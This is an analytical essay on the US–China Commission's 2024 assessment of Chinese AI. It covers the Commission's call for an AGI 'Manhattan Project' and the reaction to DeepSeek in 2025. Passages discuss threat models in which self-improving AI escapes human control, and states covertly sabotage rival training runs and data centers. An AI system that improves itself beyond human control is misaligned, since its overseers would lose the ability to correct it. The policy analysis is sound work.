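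Most of the evidence on Chinese AI chips concerned Huawei's Ascend 910B. A Huawei executive, Wang Tao, claimed that it had up to 80 percent of the performance of Nvidia's A100 in training language models and beat the A100 by 20 percent in some other tests. The Commission also cited an independent check by CSET, which compared the chip with its predecessor and found a smaller improvement than advertised. Huawei had also reduced the number of active cores, probably because its manufacturer, SMIC, was making too many flawed chips or could not make enough. For the next chip, the 910C, the Commission cited Huawei's claim that it roughly matched Nvidia's H100, and a newspaper report of production delays.

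The Commission concluded that China was unlikely to catch up in making high-end AI chips at scale with its current technology. It added that national security uses probably need only a fraction of the AI hardware that the commercial market does. This point deserved more than the one sentence it got, because the Commerce Department had justified the October 2022 controls largely by what the Chinese military might do with the chips. If the PLA needs relatively few, it may be able to get by on expensive Chinese chips made at low yields, and the controls would then hold back Chinese companies more than the PLA.

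The most original passage is about software. Nvidia's chips come with CUDA, a programming platform that four million developers use. As more developers learn CUDA, more companies buy Nvidia chips, which leads more developers to learn CUDA. Huawei was trying to create the same loop with its own platform, CANN, and AI framework, MindSpore. In July 2023 it claimed 1.8 million developers, and it also said that nearly half of China's large language models were training on its system. The second figure counts small and large models equally. The *Financial Times* had reported that programmers in China found CANN full of bugs.

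The Commission thought Huawei might succeed anyway, because it had done so with phones. After Washington cut it off from the licensed version of Android in 2019, Western critics dismissed Huawei's replacement, HarmonyOS. Five years later, HarmonyOS was running on more than 900 million devices. This shows that a protected home market can sustain an inferior product until it improves. The precedent is weaker for hardware, because loyal customers do not raise a chip factory's yield.

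### Computing power, owned and rented

The Commission based its finding that the United States led in total compute largely on one June 2024 study for the National Bureau of Asian Research by Paul Triolo and Kendra Schaefer, two analysts of Chinese technology. They wrote that American companies were acquiring tens or even hundreds of thousands of advanced Nvidia chips, a scale largely out of reach for Chinese companies. The Commission gave no comparable totals for the two countries. Chinese ministries had set a target of raising national computing power from 197 exaflops (quintillions of calculations a second) in 2023 to 300 in 2025. They ranked China second in the world but gave no figure for the United States.

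The Commission reported that Amazon, Microsoft and Google held 67 percent of the world cloud computing market, while Alibaba, Tencent and Huawei held about 8 percent. Within China, the three Chinese companies held 72 percent. Beijing was moving data centers to western provinces, where land and power are cheap, in a project called Eastern Data Western Computing. By June 2024 the government had put roughly $6.2 billion into it, and other sources had put in over $28 billion more.

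The Commission had stronger evidence on rented chips than in 2023, when its example was the speech recognition company iFlytek. Reuters had found Chinese state-linked entities using restricted Nvidia chips through cloud services from Amazon and other providers. The *Wall Street Journal* had described an Australian company that used H100s to serve Chinese AI developers. An executive at the company said that someone would naturally meet the demand because it was profitable.

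The US government was using or considering four ways to restrict Chinese access to cloud computing. Chip controls already covered Chinese companies operating abroad, another rule limited what Americans could knowingly do for them, and officials were pressing individual foreign firms to exclude Chinese customers. The Commerce Department had also proposed that American cloud providers check and report foreign customers who train large models. The Commission found limits in all four measures and noted that no law gave the government a general power over cloud access comparable to its power over exports.

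### Models: one year behind, or two?

The Commission wrote that most experts thought the United States led in generative AI, and it cited three estimates of the gap. In February 2024, more than a dozen industry insiders and engineers told the *New York Times* that Chinese companies were at least a year behind. In April, Alibaba's chairman, Joe Tsai, said China was two years or more behind. By June, some analysts thought that Baidu's ERNIE Bot and Zhipu's GLM-4 roughly matched OpenAI's GPT-4 on some measures.

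The June claim of matching GPT-4 is consistent with a lag of a bit more than a year, since OpenAI had released GPT-4 fifteen months earlier, in March 2023. The Commission acknowledged that comparison was hard while the leading models kept changing.

The chapter had little evidence from tests. Baidu claimed that an ERNIE model had beaten GPT-4 on a set of over 13,000 multiple-choice questions in Chinese, but the same model did worse than GPT-4 on a test from a group of American universities. Much of the chapter's other evidence was anecdotal, such as the 2023 launch at which Baidu's chief executive, Robin Li, admitted partway through that the demonstration was a recording. Li also made one of the better criticisms of Chinese AI when he told a conference in July 2024 that the country had too many models and was wasting computing power on them. The chapter doesn't mention DeepSeek, the Chinese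 developer that commissioners would have to address within a year.

The Commission saw censorship as a handicap. Before releasing a chatbot, a Chinese company had to test it on 20,000 to 70,000 questions and submit 5,000 to 10,000 questions that the chatbot would refuse to answer, about half of them on political ideology and criticism of the Communist Party. These requirements are a burden, and they probably make Chinese chatbots worse on history and politics. The Commission offered no evidence that censorship made the chatbots worse at programming or mathematics.

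The Commission worried about open models carrying technology from the United States to China. It drew on a *New York Times* report that Chinese companies relied almost entirely on underlying American systems. OpenAI was able to cut off Chinese users in July 2024 because its models were closed, but nobody can withdraw an open model that people have already downloaded. By November 2026 the two House chairmen were complaining about the reverse, American companies building on Chinese open models.

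### Old data about data

The Commission judged that China had the advantage in the quantity of data about its citizens, partly because of its surveillance network, and that the United States had better-organized data from a wider range of people. These claims are plausible, but nearly all come from one June 2019 article by Matt Sheehan, a specialist on Chinese technology. The forecast that China would produce 48.6 zettabytes of data in 2025 and the United States 30.6 was from February 2019. Both sources predated ChatGPT, and developers had since learned to train models on a large part of the public internet, so the balance between the two countries' own stores of data may no longer have meant the same thing.

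The Commission also reported that China had set up a National Data Administration in 2023 and that 48 state-supervised exchanges were buying and selling data. It called the exchanges critical to Beijing's plans. It took the number from a *Financial Times* article but left out the article's headline finding that companies were shunning the official exchanges.

### People, papers and adoption

The best figures in the chapter are about talent. MacroPolo had updated its count of where leading AI researchers worked.

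| Where researchers worked | 2019 | 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Top 2 percent, United States | 65% | 57% |
| Top 2 percent, China | under 3% | 12% |
| Top 20 percent, United States | 59% | 42% |
| Top 20 percent, China | 11% | 28% |

The United States still had nearly five times as many of the very best researchers as China, but China's share had at least quadrupled in three years. Many of the comparisons in the Commission's earlier reports covered a single point in time, while this one shows change over time. It also shows that China was getting better at keeping or recovering its researchers, which was an open question in 2023. The table doesn't show how much of the change came from people returning and how much from people never leaving.

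The Commission added that China had created over 2,000 undergraduate AI programs at more than 300 of its "most elite universities". No country has 300 universities at that level, and Denis Simon had said the year before that China had 25 or 30 good universities.

China had produced about 575,000 AI papers to America's 359,000, but American papers had more citations, 13.3 million to 8.8 million. That is roughly 37 citations per American paper and 15 per Chinese one. Some of the difference may arise because recent papers have had less time to collect citations and China's output may have grown faster.

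The Commission gave adoption the least attention. Its comparison is a single sentence on the "diffusion deficit" that Jeffrey Ding had described to it in 2023.

### The PLA's purchases and a robot dog

The main evidence on military AI was a CSET study of PLA contracts from April to November 2020. Of almost 2,000 contracts, 119 were directly about AI. Autonomous vehicles accounted for 38 percent of these, intelligence and surveillance for 17 percent, and maintenance and logistics for 16 percent. Automatic target recognition and command systems made up 4 percent each. The Commission warned that the figures were old, covered only public contracts and preceded ChatGPT.

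The chapter also gave reasons to doubt that the PLA would rely heavily on AI in command. The Party keeps tight control of military decisions, and one scholar the chapter cited thought Xi's preferences would probably override a machine's advice. The PLA also lacked combat data. However, these reasons apply to high-level decisions and would do little to stop the PLA from using AI to sort satellite images.

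The Commission now had evidence that AI was being used in influence operations, which in 2023 had been only a suggestion. Microsoft had traced AI-generated content to a group it called Storm-1376, which operated across 175 websites and in 58 languages. The group made fake audio and video during Taiwan's January 2024 election. Microsoft believed this was the first use of AI to influence a foreign vote. William Lai, one of the group's main targets, won the presidency.

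One example of military-civil fusion came from a joint exercise with Cambodia in May 2024, where the PLA displayed a robot dog with a rifle on its back. The robot was a modified product of the Chinese company Unitree, which says it does not sell to the PLA. If that is true, the PLA obtained the robot without the company's cooperation, and screening companies may not be enough to prevent such transfers.

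### Mistakes in the text

On the day the report came out, Obsolete's *China Hawks are Manufacturing an AI Arms Race* listed several technical errors in it. The following errors are in the technology chapter.

- The Commission refers to OpenAI's "ChatGPT-3". There was no such product, and ChatGPT started out on a model called GPT-3.5. Obsolete complained that the report did this repeatedly, but the name occurs only once in the technology chapter.
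- Generative models "can transmit algorithms into text, images, audio, video, and code". They produce these things, and no algorithm is transmitted into anything.
- The Commission calls OpenAI "a closed model", although OpenAI is a company.
- The definition of AGI is inconsistent. It covers systems "as good as or better than" humans and then requires them to surpass the best human minds at every task. A system that merely equaled people would pass the first test and fail the second. In March 2026 a USCC working group was still citing the 2024 report for its definition.

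The Commission also made an addition error. It lists 33 clusters of data centers abroad for Huawei, 28 for Alibaba and 22 for Tencent, but gives the total as 81 instead of 83. Obsolete, for its part, wrongly said the whole report has 344 endnotes, when this chapter alone has more than 600.

These errors don't affect the finding that the United States was ahead, but they suggest that nobody who knew much about language models had read the draft closely. The muddled definition is the most serious error, because Congress would need to know what it was paying for.

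### Recommendations on robots, devices and investors

Apart from the proposal for a national AGI program, three of the chapter's recommendations touch on AI.

- Congress should consider restricting or banning imports of advanced humanoid robots controlled by Chinese entities.
- Congress should encourage the administration to extend its planned rules on internet-connected vehicles to Chinese machinery, appliances and other devices that can connect to a remote operator.
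- Congress should forbid China-based investors to hold board seats or information rights in strategic technology sectors.

The first was a precaution, since the Commission itself reported that humanoid robots in China were mainly for research and their makers had no commercial sales yet. The Commission may have wanted to act early because of what had happened with batteries, which the same chapter covers. China already dominated the battery industry, and American carmakers and power companies had come to depend on it.

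The third has little support in the AI pages, which contain no case of a Chinese investor learning secrets by sitting on an American AI company's board. The investment figure in those pages is instead for American investors, who had taken part in deals worth at least $40.2 billion for 251 Chinese AI companies.

The Commission had identified two gaps in American policy, on cloud access and on open models. None of the chapter's recommendations would close either.

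### What the record contains on AGI

The term AGI appears only in the chapter's recommendation, not in the key findings, the 26 pages on AI or the closing discussion of what the findings mean for the United States. The Commission cites no witness, Chinese official or document as evidence of a Chinese program to build AGI.

On Beijing's intentions, the chapter cites the 2017 AI plan and its goal for 2030. When Google's AlphaGo defeated the country's best Go player that May, Chinese commentators called it a "Sputnik moment". In 2024 Premier Li Qiang announced an "AI+" initiative to modernize traditional industries, and the PLA hoped to leapfrog the American military. This is good evidence that Beijing wanted growth, self-sufficiency and a stronger military from AI, but it could have wanted all three without trying to build AGI.

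Obsolete reached the same conclusion about the whole report, finding that it mentioned AGI only in the passages recommending a race for it. The article acknowledged that China might still be pursuing AGI, but asked why the Commission would have left out solid evidence of this if there were any.

Helberg had come close to the idea in his opening statement in February, when he described AI as a system that "can solve any puzzle", though he did not use the term. His examples were finding a software flaw, predicting a chess move, spotting tanks in a satellite image and anticipating an adversary's response. He did not say that China was trying to build one machine that could do all of these.

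## The 2024 recommendation for a national AGI program

Nine months after that hearing, USCC's *2024 Report to Congress* (2024) called for a "Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" an AGI capability. This was the first of the report's ten key recommendations to Congress, and it was about 130 words long. The Manhattan Project was the crash program in which the US government and its contractors built the first atomic bombs during the Second World War.

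### What the Commission asked for

The Commission defined AGI as systems that at least equal people in every kind of mental work, and added that they would outdo even the best human minds at any task. It then recommended two actions for Congress.

The first was to give the executive branch broad authority to sign multiyear contracts, with funding for leading AI, cloud and data center companies "and others". Congress normally provides money a year at a time, and agencies generally can't promise money they don't yet have. This is a problem for companies building data centers, which take years to finish and longer to pay off. With multiyear authority, an agency could commit to buying, say, five years of computing, and the company could borrow against the contract.

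The Commission gave no budget and did not say which agency would run the program. Commissioner Mike Kuiken told Axios (2025) that the work would have to be done through contracts with AI companies, and that the Commission had left the details to the executive branch. He added that the Manhattan Project and the Apollo moon program had also used contracts with industry. That is true, but the Army ran the Manhattan Project, and the government owned its factories and bombs. The Commission did not say who would own an AGI that a company built with public money.

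The other action was for the secretary of defense to give a "DX rating" to items in the "artificial intelligence ecosystem". Under the Defense Production Act, the government can require companies to accept orders for approved defense programs and fill them ahead of other customers' orders. The federal purchasing rule on *Priorities and Allocations* sets two priority ratings, DO and DX. Suppliers must put DO orders ahead of unrated ones, and DX orders ahead of both. According to the Department of Defense, this order of priority applies at every level of the supply chain when a delivery date requires it.

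Suppose a company building a data center for the program needs electrical transformers, and the manufacturer has a two-year backlog. With a DX rating, the manufacturer would have to move the company's order ahead of orders from hospitals and orders for most weapons. The manufacturer's suppliers would have to give the same priority to the parts.

Very few programs get a DX rating, according to NDIA, a defense industry association. Only the secretary or deputy secretary of defense can approve one. An older Department of Defense list of DX programs includes missile defense, a reconnaissance program and the president's helicopters. Giving AI the rating would therefore have marked it as a high priority.

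A DX rating moves an order ahead of others but doesn't increase the supply of transformers or chips. It could make Nvidia serve the program before other American AI companies, but it could not compel TSMC's factories in Taiwan to make more chips. All DX orders rank equally, so the rating loses value as more orders carry it, and the "ecosystem" is broad enough to include many. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Defense Priorities and Allocations System (DPAS)* (2024) already covers what a supplier should do when rated orders of equal priority conflict.

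The recommendation includes nothing on preventing theft of the technology, keeping the system under human control, or deciding when the program has succeeded.

### Who proposed it

Kuiken told Axios that he had proposed the idea. He had spent more than five years as national security adviser to Senator Chuck Schumer, then the majority leader, who also appointed him to the Commission. According to Axios (2024), he left for the private sector in May 2024, a week before Schumer and three other senators published a report on AI.

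In making his case, Kuiken told fellow commissioners to assume that China's progress could surprise them at any time, and not to wait for the intelligence agencies to discover that China was further ahead than they had thought. When the report came out, he said that the United States would be at a "perpetual strategic disadvantage" if China reached AGI first (The Washington Times, 2024).

Jacob Helberg said that "China is racing towards AGI" and that countries first to exploit rapid technological change often shift the balance of power (Tong and Martina, 2024, *US government commission pushes Manhattan Project-style AI initiative*, Reuters). He suggested faster permits for data centers as one way the government could help.

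All twelve commissioners approved the report, though AGI may not have been every commissioner's top priority. At the briefing, Kimberly Glas described ending the tariff exemption for packages worth under $800 as one of the most critical recommendations.

The idea was already popular in Silicon Valley. In *The Project*, part of his 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*, the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner forecast that in about 2026 or 2027 officials would be asking whether they needed an AGI Manhattan Project. He thought Beijing would probably have started a formidable effort of its own by then. The company Gladstone AI wrote in *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025) that people in the AI industry had discussed such a project for years before Aschenbrenner brought it to a wider audience.

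Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* traces the broader argument to an official commission on AI and national security chaired by Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google. In 2021 that commission warned about China's plans and called for a fivefold increase in Pentagon spending on AI. Kuiken did not credit any of these sources in the published interview, so their influence on the US–China Commission is a guess, though a reasonable one.

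### Helberg's industry ties

While Helberg was a commissioner, he advised Alex Karp, the chief executive of Palantir, which sells data and AI software to the military. The Intercept's *Tech Official Pushing TikTok Ban Could Reap Windfall From U.S.–China Cold War* (2024), published eight months before the AGI recommendation, was about his campaign against TikTok. William Hartung, who studies the arms industry at the Quincy Institute, told The Intercept that the two roles were a "clear conflict-of-interest", because tension with China could bring Palantir more business. Other experts saw no apparent legal bar to his serving. Scott Amey of the Project on Government Oversight thought Helberg should make clear whom he was speaking for. Helberg's official biography began with the Palantir job, but The Intercept found that nobody had mentioned it at the February hearing on AI. Responsible Statecraft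 reported that Helberg strenuously denies having a conflict of interest.

Helberg later joined the Trump administration as an under secretary of state. Bloomberg Tax's *Ex-Palantir Adviser to Keep SpaceX, OpenAI Stakes in Trump Role* (2025) described a May 2025 filing in which he said he would keep investments in OpenAI, the weapons maker Anduril and other technology companies. The OpenAI stake is more relevant to the recommendation than his Palantir job, because OpenAI was an obvious candidate for money meant for leading AI companies. It is unclear from the article whether Helberg held the stake when he voted. The Senate confirmed him on 7 October 2025, and he certified in the Office of Government Ethics' *Ethics Agreement Compliance Certification* that he had resigned from the positions he had promised to leave.

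Kuiken has industry ties too. USCC's *Michael Kuiken* page says he runs a firm that advises founders, chief executives and investors. He joined the Anthropic council, which the company created in August 2025, after the 2024 recommendation.

A commissioner's word is therefore not enough to establish that China is racing toward AGI, and Helberg gave Reuters no other evidence, though the proposal may still be right.

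### The argument, premise by premise

The Commission never set out its argument in full. Pieced together from the recommendation and the interviews, it goes roughly like this:

1. AGI is near enough to justify a crash program.
2. The first country to build it will gain a lasting advantage.
3. China is racing to build it.
4. A government program would get the United States there sooner than companies would by themselves.

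The commissioners also took for granted that trying to win would not cause something worse than losing.

#### How near?

Kuiken told Axios that AGI "seems to be the direction that everyone is headed". This fairly describes what the leading companies want, but it isn't a forecast, and the recommendation did not include one. In 2024, reasonable people could doubt that AGI was near enough to plan around, but AI has progressed so quickly since then that the premise now looks much stronger.

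The Commission's definition of AGI blurs together two systems, one that equals people across all cognitive work and one that beats the best human mind at every task. The first could arrive years before the second and would be enormously valuable, but a rival with a slightly worse version might cope fairly well. The second could be decisive. The Commission's case for a national program needed a system that was both near and decisive, and the definition obscures the possibility that the nearer system would not be the decisive one.

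#### Would the lead last?

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) criticizes the proposal but gives the best explanation of why being first might matter so much. It describes a hypothetical AI that can do world-class AI research at 100 times human speed. Its developer runs 10,000 copies, which design the next generation of AI. Even if this made overall progress only ten times faster, a decade of development would take a year. By the time a rival one year behind had built the same AI, the leader would be about ten years ahead at the old rate of progress.

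The leading country might then use its AI to develop weapons. Hendrycks and colleagues mention cyberweapons that could suddenly destroy a country's infrastructure, and sensors that could find nuclear submarines. They think the advantage might last for years, or indefinitely.

The value of a lead depends on how large the speedup is. Without one, a country a year ahead stays a year ahead. Most estimates of America's lead that the Commission cited in 2024 were one or two years. The writer Gwern Branwen, in a comment reprinted by Obsolete, asked what the United States would do with that year. It could hack Chinese AI projects, bomb them, license its own AI to Beijing, or enjoy faster economic growth until China caught up. Branwen argued that a country gains nothing lasting from a lead unless it is prepared to stop its rivals from following. The United States was the only nuclear power for four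 years after 1945, until the Soviet Union built its own bomb. The commissioners never said how they wanted to use an American lead.

Hendrycks and colleagues also think that people will most likely lose control of AI if they let it improve itself at full speed with existing safeguards. Such self-improvement is the same process that could make a short lead permanent. They recall that some Manhattan Project scientists feared a nuclear test might ignite the atmosphere. The physicist Arthur Compton set the acceptable risk at three in a million, and the test went ahead because calculations put the risk below that. Hendrycks and colleagues warn that officials in an AI race might accept a risk above 10 percent.

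When Axios raised this danger, Kuiken acknowledged risks "along the way" but said he would rather the American government had AGI than the Chinese government. That preference doesn't address the danger, because it matters much less which government paid for the system if nobody can control it. Randall Schriver, then the vice chair, thought the administration would accept some regulation as the technology developed. He was more concerned about American complacency.

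#### Is Beijing trying to build AGI?

The AI pages of the 2024 report contained no evidence of a Chinese AGI program. Garrison Lovely, the journalist behind Obsolete, asked Helberg about his claim but got no reply. Lovely also compared the 2030 market target in China's 2017 AI plan, which he put at about $190 billion in current dollars, with a forecast of $155 billion for China that year. Beijing seemed to hope for a large industry, whereas some forecasters think AGI could more than double income per person in a single year. The comparison helps interpret the 2017 plan, but that plan is weak evidence of what Chinese leaders wanted seven years later.

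Branwen pointed to the physicist Steve Hsu, who had spent years telling Americans not to underestimate Chinese science. After talking to investors, researchers and officials in China in 2024, Hsu reported that there was no Chinese Manhattan Project and little interest in a race. He said people there expected to catch up cheaply once someone else had shown what worked. This is one visitor's impression, but it carries some weight because Hsu is inclined to emphasize Chinese strength.

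Lovely compared the situation to the "missile gap" of the late 1950s, when American officials and politicians claimed that the Soviet Union had more nuclear missiles than the United States. The Soviet Union actually had four intercontinental missiles, while the United States had dozens.

William Hannas of CSET, a former senior CIA official, is the most prominent researcher who thinks China does seek AGI. In January 2025, he and two colleagues published a study of Wuhan arguing that state-backed projects there offered China a different path to AGI. While American companies had concentrated on large language models, Wuhan was putting "embodied" AI into industry, commerce and public administration, where it could learn from contact with the physical world. If Hannas is right, Americans who compare only chips and chatbots could miss much of the competition.

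Chinese companies have also been open about pursuing AGI. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in 2024 that it was the company's goal, and Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, said the same of Alibaba in February 2025. In April 2023 the Communist Party's Politburo called for attention to the development of *tongyong rengong zhineng*. This is the usual Chinese term for AGI, but it can also mean general-purpose AI, such as a chatbot that handles many kinds of request, so the statement does not amount to an order to build a machine that surpasses the human mind.

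Chan (2026), a China specialist at the Brookings Institution, took the opposite view from Hannas. Chan told the House Select Committee that Chinese policymakers were developing everything from chips to applications, but with the goal of using AI rather than achieving AGI. The central government's main AI policy of 2025, which the State Council issued in August, fits this description. It set targets for adoption of AI agents and AI-equipped devices to exceed 70 percent by 2027 and 90 percent by 2030, but no comparable deadline for AGI.

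Hannas and Chan disagree less than they seem to, because "China" can mean a company in Hangzhou, a laboratory in Wuhan or the leadership in Beijing. There is good evidence that some Chinese companies and state-backed researchers want AGI, and that the central government's published priority is adoption. The two aims are compatible, and a country that uses AI throughout its factories may learn things that help it build AGI. But nobody has produced public evidence of a Chinese crash program like the one the Commission wanted for the United States.

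Kuiken's answer is that such evidence might come too late. According to The Washington Times (2025), he said at a May 2025 event that he assumed China's best AI was "behind the curtain", and that Americans should always assume this. But no evidence can count against hidden progress if one always assumes it. DeepSeek's sudden success in January 2025 gave him a good example of American surprise, but it showed only that a Chinese company was better than many Americans had expected, not that Beijing was running an AGI program.

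I would state the premise more modestly. Chinese companies are trying to build AGI, and Beijing could support them much more heavily if it became convinced that this was urgent. This is worrying enough to justify good intelligence work, but it is a weaker argument for an American crash program, which could itself convince Beijing. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) warns that an American national project would probably alarm other countries.

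#### Would a government program be faster?

At the May event, Kuiken estimated the cost at $10 billion to $30 billion over several years. Hendrycks and colleagues put the cost of the Manhattan Project at 0.4 percent of American GDP, which would be roughly $120 billion today. Amazon, Microsoft, Google and Meta together planned to spend more than $300 billion on capital projects in 2025, mainly on data centers. Kuiken's sum would have been a useful addition to that spending, but far below the scale of the Manhattan Project.

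A much larger program could make a bigger difference. Berg and Ho (2025), in *How big could an "AI Manhattan Project" get?*, estimated that a national project could bring forward growth in AI computing power by two years, about as long as the American lead in some of the Commission's estimates. However, this would bring AGI two years earlier only if a lack of computing power was the main thing holding researchers back.

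The government can also provide more than money. Helberg wanted quicker permits, and Schriver wanted changes to how the government buys technology. Both changes could help American companies without a national AGI project.

*Beyond a Manhattan Project for Artificial General Intelligence* (Chessen and Martell, 2025) agreed with the Commission that American leadership in AGI was vital, but called it a strategic mistake to model the effort on something as narrow as the Manhattan Project. Chessen and Martell preferred the Apollo program, which they saw as a whole-of-society effort. Kuiken had named both programs as examples, so the disagreement may be partly about labels. But an Apollo-style project would give universities and other industries a larger role than a Manhattan-style one, which suggests secrecy and a single objective.

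*An AI Manhattan Project is Not Inevitable* accepts as plausible that greater investment will lead to AGI and that AGI will be essential to military competition, but disputes Aschenbrenner's conclusion that the national security state must therefore take over the research. The government already depends on private companies for plenty of important military technology.

Security is a better reason for government involvement than speed. Gladstone AI concluded that the Chinese Communist Party had "almost certainly" penetrated every leading American AI laboratory. The company had interviewed laboratory staff, intelligence officers, hackers and others, according to The Washington Times. Outsiders can't easily check its conclusion, but if it is even partly right, a program that speeds up American laboratories could also speed up their Chinese rivals. Washington would need to protect the research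 before accelerating it, but the Commission's recommendation covers only acceleration.

*Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) cites the Commission's proposal and warns that a single government project without enough caution and security could do more damage than leaving development to companies. However, *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* notes that centralising development would leave Washington fewer developers to coordinate if it later wanted to slow down or stop. The Commission's proposal would provide little of this benefit, because it would pay several companies to go faster while leaving them separate.

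### Would China try to stop it?

The best-known objection to the proposal comes from "Superintelligence Strategy," a paper by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang. Schmidt had chaired the commission that called for more military AI in 2021, and Wang was then running Scale AI, a defense contractor. The paper supports competing with China and recommends that the United States make more AI chips at home and adopt AI weapons. But it rejects a Manhattan Project for AGI on the grounds that China would act before the project succeeded.

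Hendrycks and colleagues argue that an American project to build superintelligence (AI vastly better than people at nearly everything) would threaten China whether or not the United States could control the result. With control, the United States could dictate terms to China, and without it, everyone would be in danger. China would therefore have reason to act before the project was finished. It might begin by spying on the project and covertly spoiling training runs, then move on to larger cyberattacks and, in the extreme case, physical attacks on the data centers. The United States would have the same reasons to sabotage a Chinese project. Hendrycks and colleagues think this standoff already exists and call it Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the mutual assured destruction of the nuclear age.

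"Superintelligence Strategy" illustrates the danger of such a program with a compound in the American desert that satellites could easily spot. The compound would need the best researchers, many of whom would have to be Chinese nationals, making it hard to keep the project secret from China. The Commission recommended contracts and priority ratings rather than a compound, and companies could do the work in data centers they already own. Those data centers are also large and easy to find, so spreading the project across them would reduce the danger but not remove it.

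The historical examples from Hendrycks and colleagues give their argument less support. Bertrand Russell suggested preventive nuclear strikes on the Soviet Union, and in the early 1960s American officials seriously considered crippling China's nuclear program, but the United States did neither. China tested its first bomb in 1964 after a national effort called Project 596, which USCC cited in 2024 as an example of Chinese techno-nationalism. A threatened country may well decide that sabotage is too risky. Hendrycks and colleagues are too confident that China would not sit idle, but even a modest chance of an attack on American data centers is a serious risk that the Commission's recommendation did not take into account.

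At the May event, Kuiken replied to critics of this kind that some people in Washington always worried about setting off a nuclear arms race, and that in AI there "basically is one going on right now". This is a decent answer to anyone who thinks the United States could avoid competition by doing nothing, but it does not answer Hendrycks and colleagues. They agree that there is a competition, but worry that a government openly trying to dominate everyone else with AI would make it more dangerous.

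### What happened afterward

In February 2025 the commissioners were still presenting the report around Washington, and Axios noted that Congress was mostly occupied with the budget. The comparison with the Manhattan Project did catch on. According to Berg and Ho, the Energy Department repeatedly applied it to AI in the first half of 2025. Foreign Policy's *Why Washington Fixates on AI* reported that Democratic senator Elissa Slotkin had called for a similar effort.

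Congress had not yet asked for a national AGI program in December 2025, when it passed a defense authorization act requiring the Pentagon to form a steering committee to study the future of advanced AI, including AGI.

The closest thing to the Commission's proposal was the Genesis Mission, which President Trump launched by executive order on 24 November 2025 and called "comparable in urgency and ambition to the Manhattan Project". He told the Energy Department to connect its supercomputers, the government's scientific data and AI models in a single platform. Researchers would use the platform to train models for science and build AI agents that test hypotheses and automate experiments. The department had 60 days to propose at least 20 scientific challenges, in fields such as nuclear energy, biotechnology and semiconductors.

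| | The Commission's proposal | The Genesis Mission order |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | Reach AGI first | Use AI to speed up scientific discovery |
| Agency in charge | Not specified | Energy Department |
| Main work | Contracts with AI, cloud and data center companies | A shared platform for research, with company partners |
| Money | New funding from Congress, no amount given | Depends on what Congress appropriates |
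| Defense priority rating | DX | None |
| First deadline for results | None | A working demonstration on one challenge within 270 days |

The Genesis Mission resembles the Commission's recommendation mostly in being compared to the Manhattan Project and in being a national effort with private partners. Trump's order does not mention AGI. Better scientific models and automated laboratories could eventually help someone build AGI, but the program can achieve everything Trump asked for without producing it. The program also uses decades of federal research data, which companies lack. It is closer to Chessen and Martell's broad national effort than to the crash program the Commission wanted.

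## 2025: DeepSeek and the turn to manufacturing

On 20 January 2025, two months after the Commission called for a national AGI program, the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a language model whose weights anyone could download. R1 is a reasoning model, which means it works through a problem at length before answering. It surprised the industry by matching the performance of leading American models, according to CSET's *China's ability to launch DeepSeek's popular chatbot draws US government panel's scrutiny* (2025). DeepSeek had also used much less computing power than most people thought necessary. The company estimated that the final training run of V3, the model R1 was built on, cost about $5.6 million in chip rental, not counting earlier research and experiments.

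### Had the chip controls failed?

The United States had restricted chip sales to China since October 2022, partly to keep Chinese companies from building models like R1. R1 therefore suggested either that those companies were still getting the chips or that a good model needed fewer of them than American officials had assumed.

Both were partly true. DeepSeek used Nvidia's H800, which resembles the restricted H100 but passes data between chips more slowly. Chinese companies could import it legally until October 2023, as the Foundation for American Innovation's *DeepSeek's Success Reinforces the Case for Export Controls* points out. DeepSeek's engineers then addressed the chip's main weakness by making communication between chips more efficient. So R1 is good evidence that American officials set the 2022 threshold in the wrong place, but weaker evidence that controls can't work.

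The Foundation, a Washington think tank, also argued that the controls were meant to limit China's total training capacity rather than stop any one project, and had not yet had time to do so. This is reasonable, but a supporter of controls could say the same after any Chinese success, so the Foundation needs to say by what date the effect should show.

Hanna Dohmen, an analyst at CSET, came close to giving one when she testified to the Commission that February. She thought Chinese stockpiles of legally imported chips would last "the next few years", after which China would fall further behind in the number and quality of its AI chips. Until then, she said, it was "too soon to judge" whether the controls would slow Chinese AI. Her forecast assumed that more computing power would continue to produce better models.

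On 30 January 2025, the Republican chairman and the senior Democrat of the House Select Committee on the CCP asked the national security adviser, Mike Waltz, to review controls on the chips DeepSeek relied on. They also asked for tighter rules on shipments through third countries (*Moolenaar, Krishnamoorthi Call For Tightening Export Controls on Chips*, 2025). According to CSIS's *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race*, export controls would succeed only if Washington prevented large-scale smuggling and kept Huawei and SMIC from producing a real alternative to Nvidia's chips. CSIS expected both to be exceedingly difficult and thought controls could at best slow China's efforts.

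### Who is winning?

The Commission discussed DeepSeek on 6 February at its *Hearing on Made in China 2025* (2025), subtitled "Who Is Winning?" and chaired by Commissioners Mike Kuiken and Randall Schriver. None of the three panels was about language models, probably because the Commission had planned the hearing before R1 came out. Before the witnesses spoke, Kuiken said that China had made "incredible and alarming progress" in the technologies its industrial plan targeted.

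David Lin of the Special Competitive Studies Project, a nonprofit founded by Eric Schmidt, came closest to giving a scorecard. The project had compared the United States and China in twelve technologies, and Lin reported that China led in four: advanced batteries, 5G networks, commercial drones and advanced manufacturing. All four depend on big factories or extensive infrastructure. The project classed AI as contested, though Lin said the United States still led in fundamental AI research.

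The other witnesses who touched on AI included Tim Khang of the intelligence company Strider Technologies and Sunny Cheung of the Jamestown Foundation, a think tank. Cheung (2025) covered robots and other autonomous machines in *Testimony Before the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's hearing*. Reva Price, then the Commission's chair, asked Khang's panel to stop saying the glass was half full or half empty and pick a side. Khang's verdict appears in *China's Manufacturing Share to Hit 45% by 2030*, an account by the advocacy group Coalition for Prosperous America.

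| Witness | Verdict |
|---|---|
| Lin | AI is contested; R1 may be a big step toward China's AI goals for 2025 |
| Dohmen | The United States is ahead in chips and AI, but its lead is not guaranteed |
| Khang | China is doing much of the winning, but the United States is still ahead |
| Cheung | China is dominant in AI-driven robotics but needs foreign AI chips and sensors |

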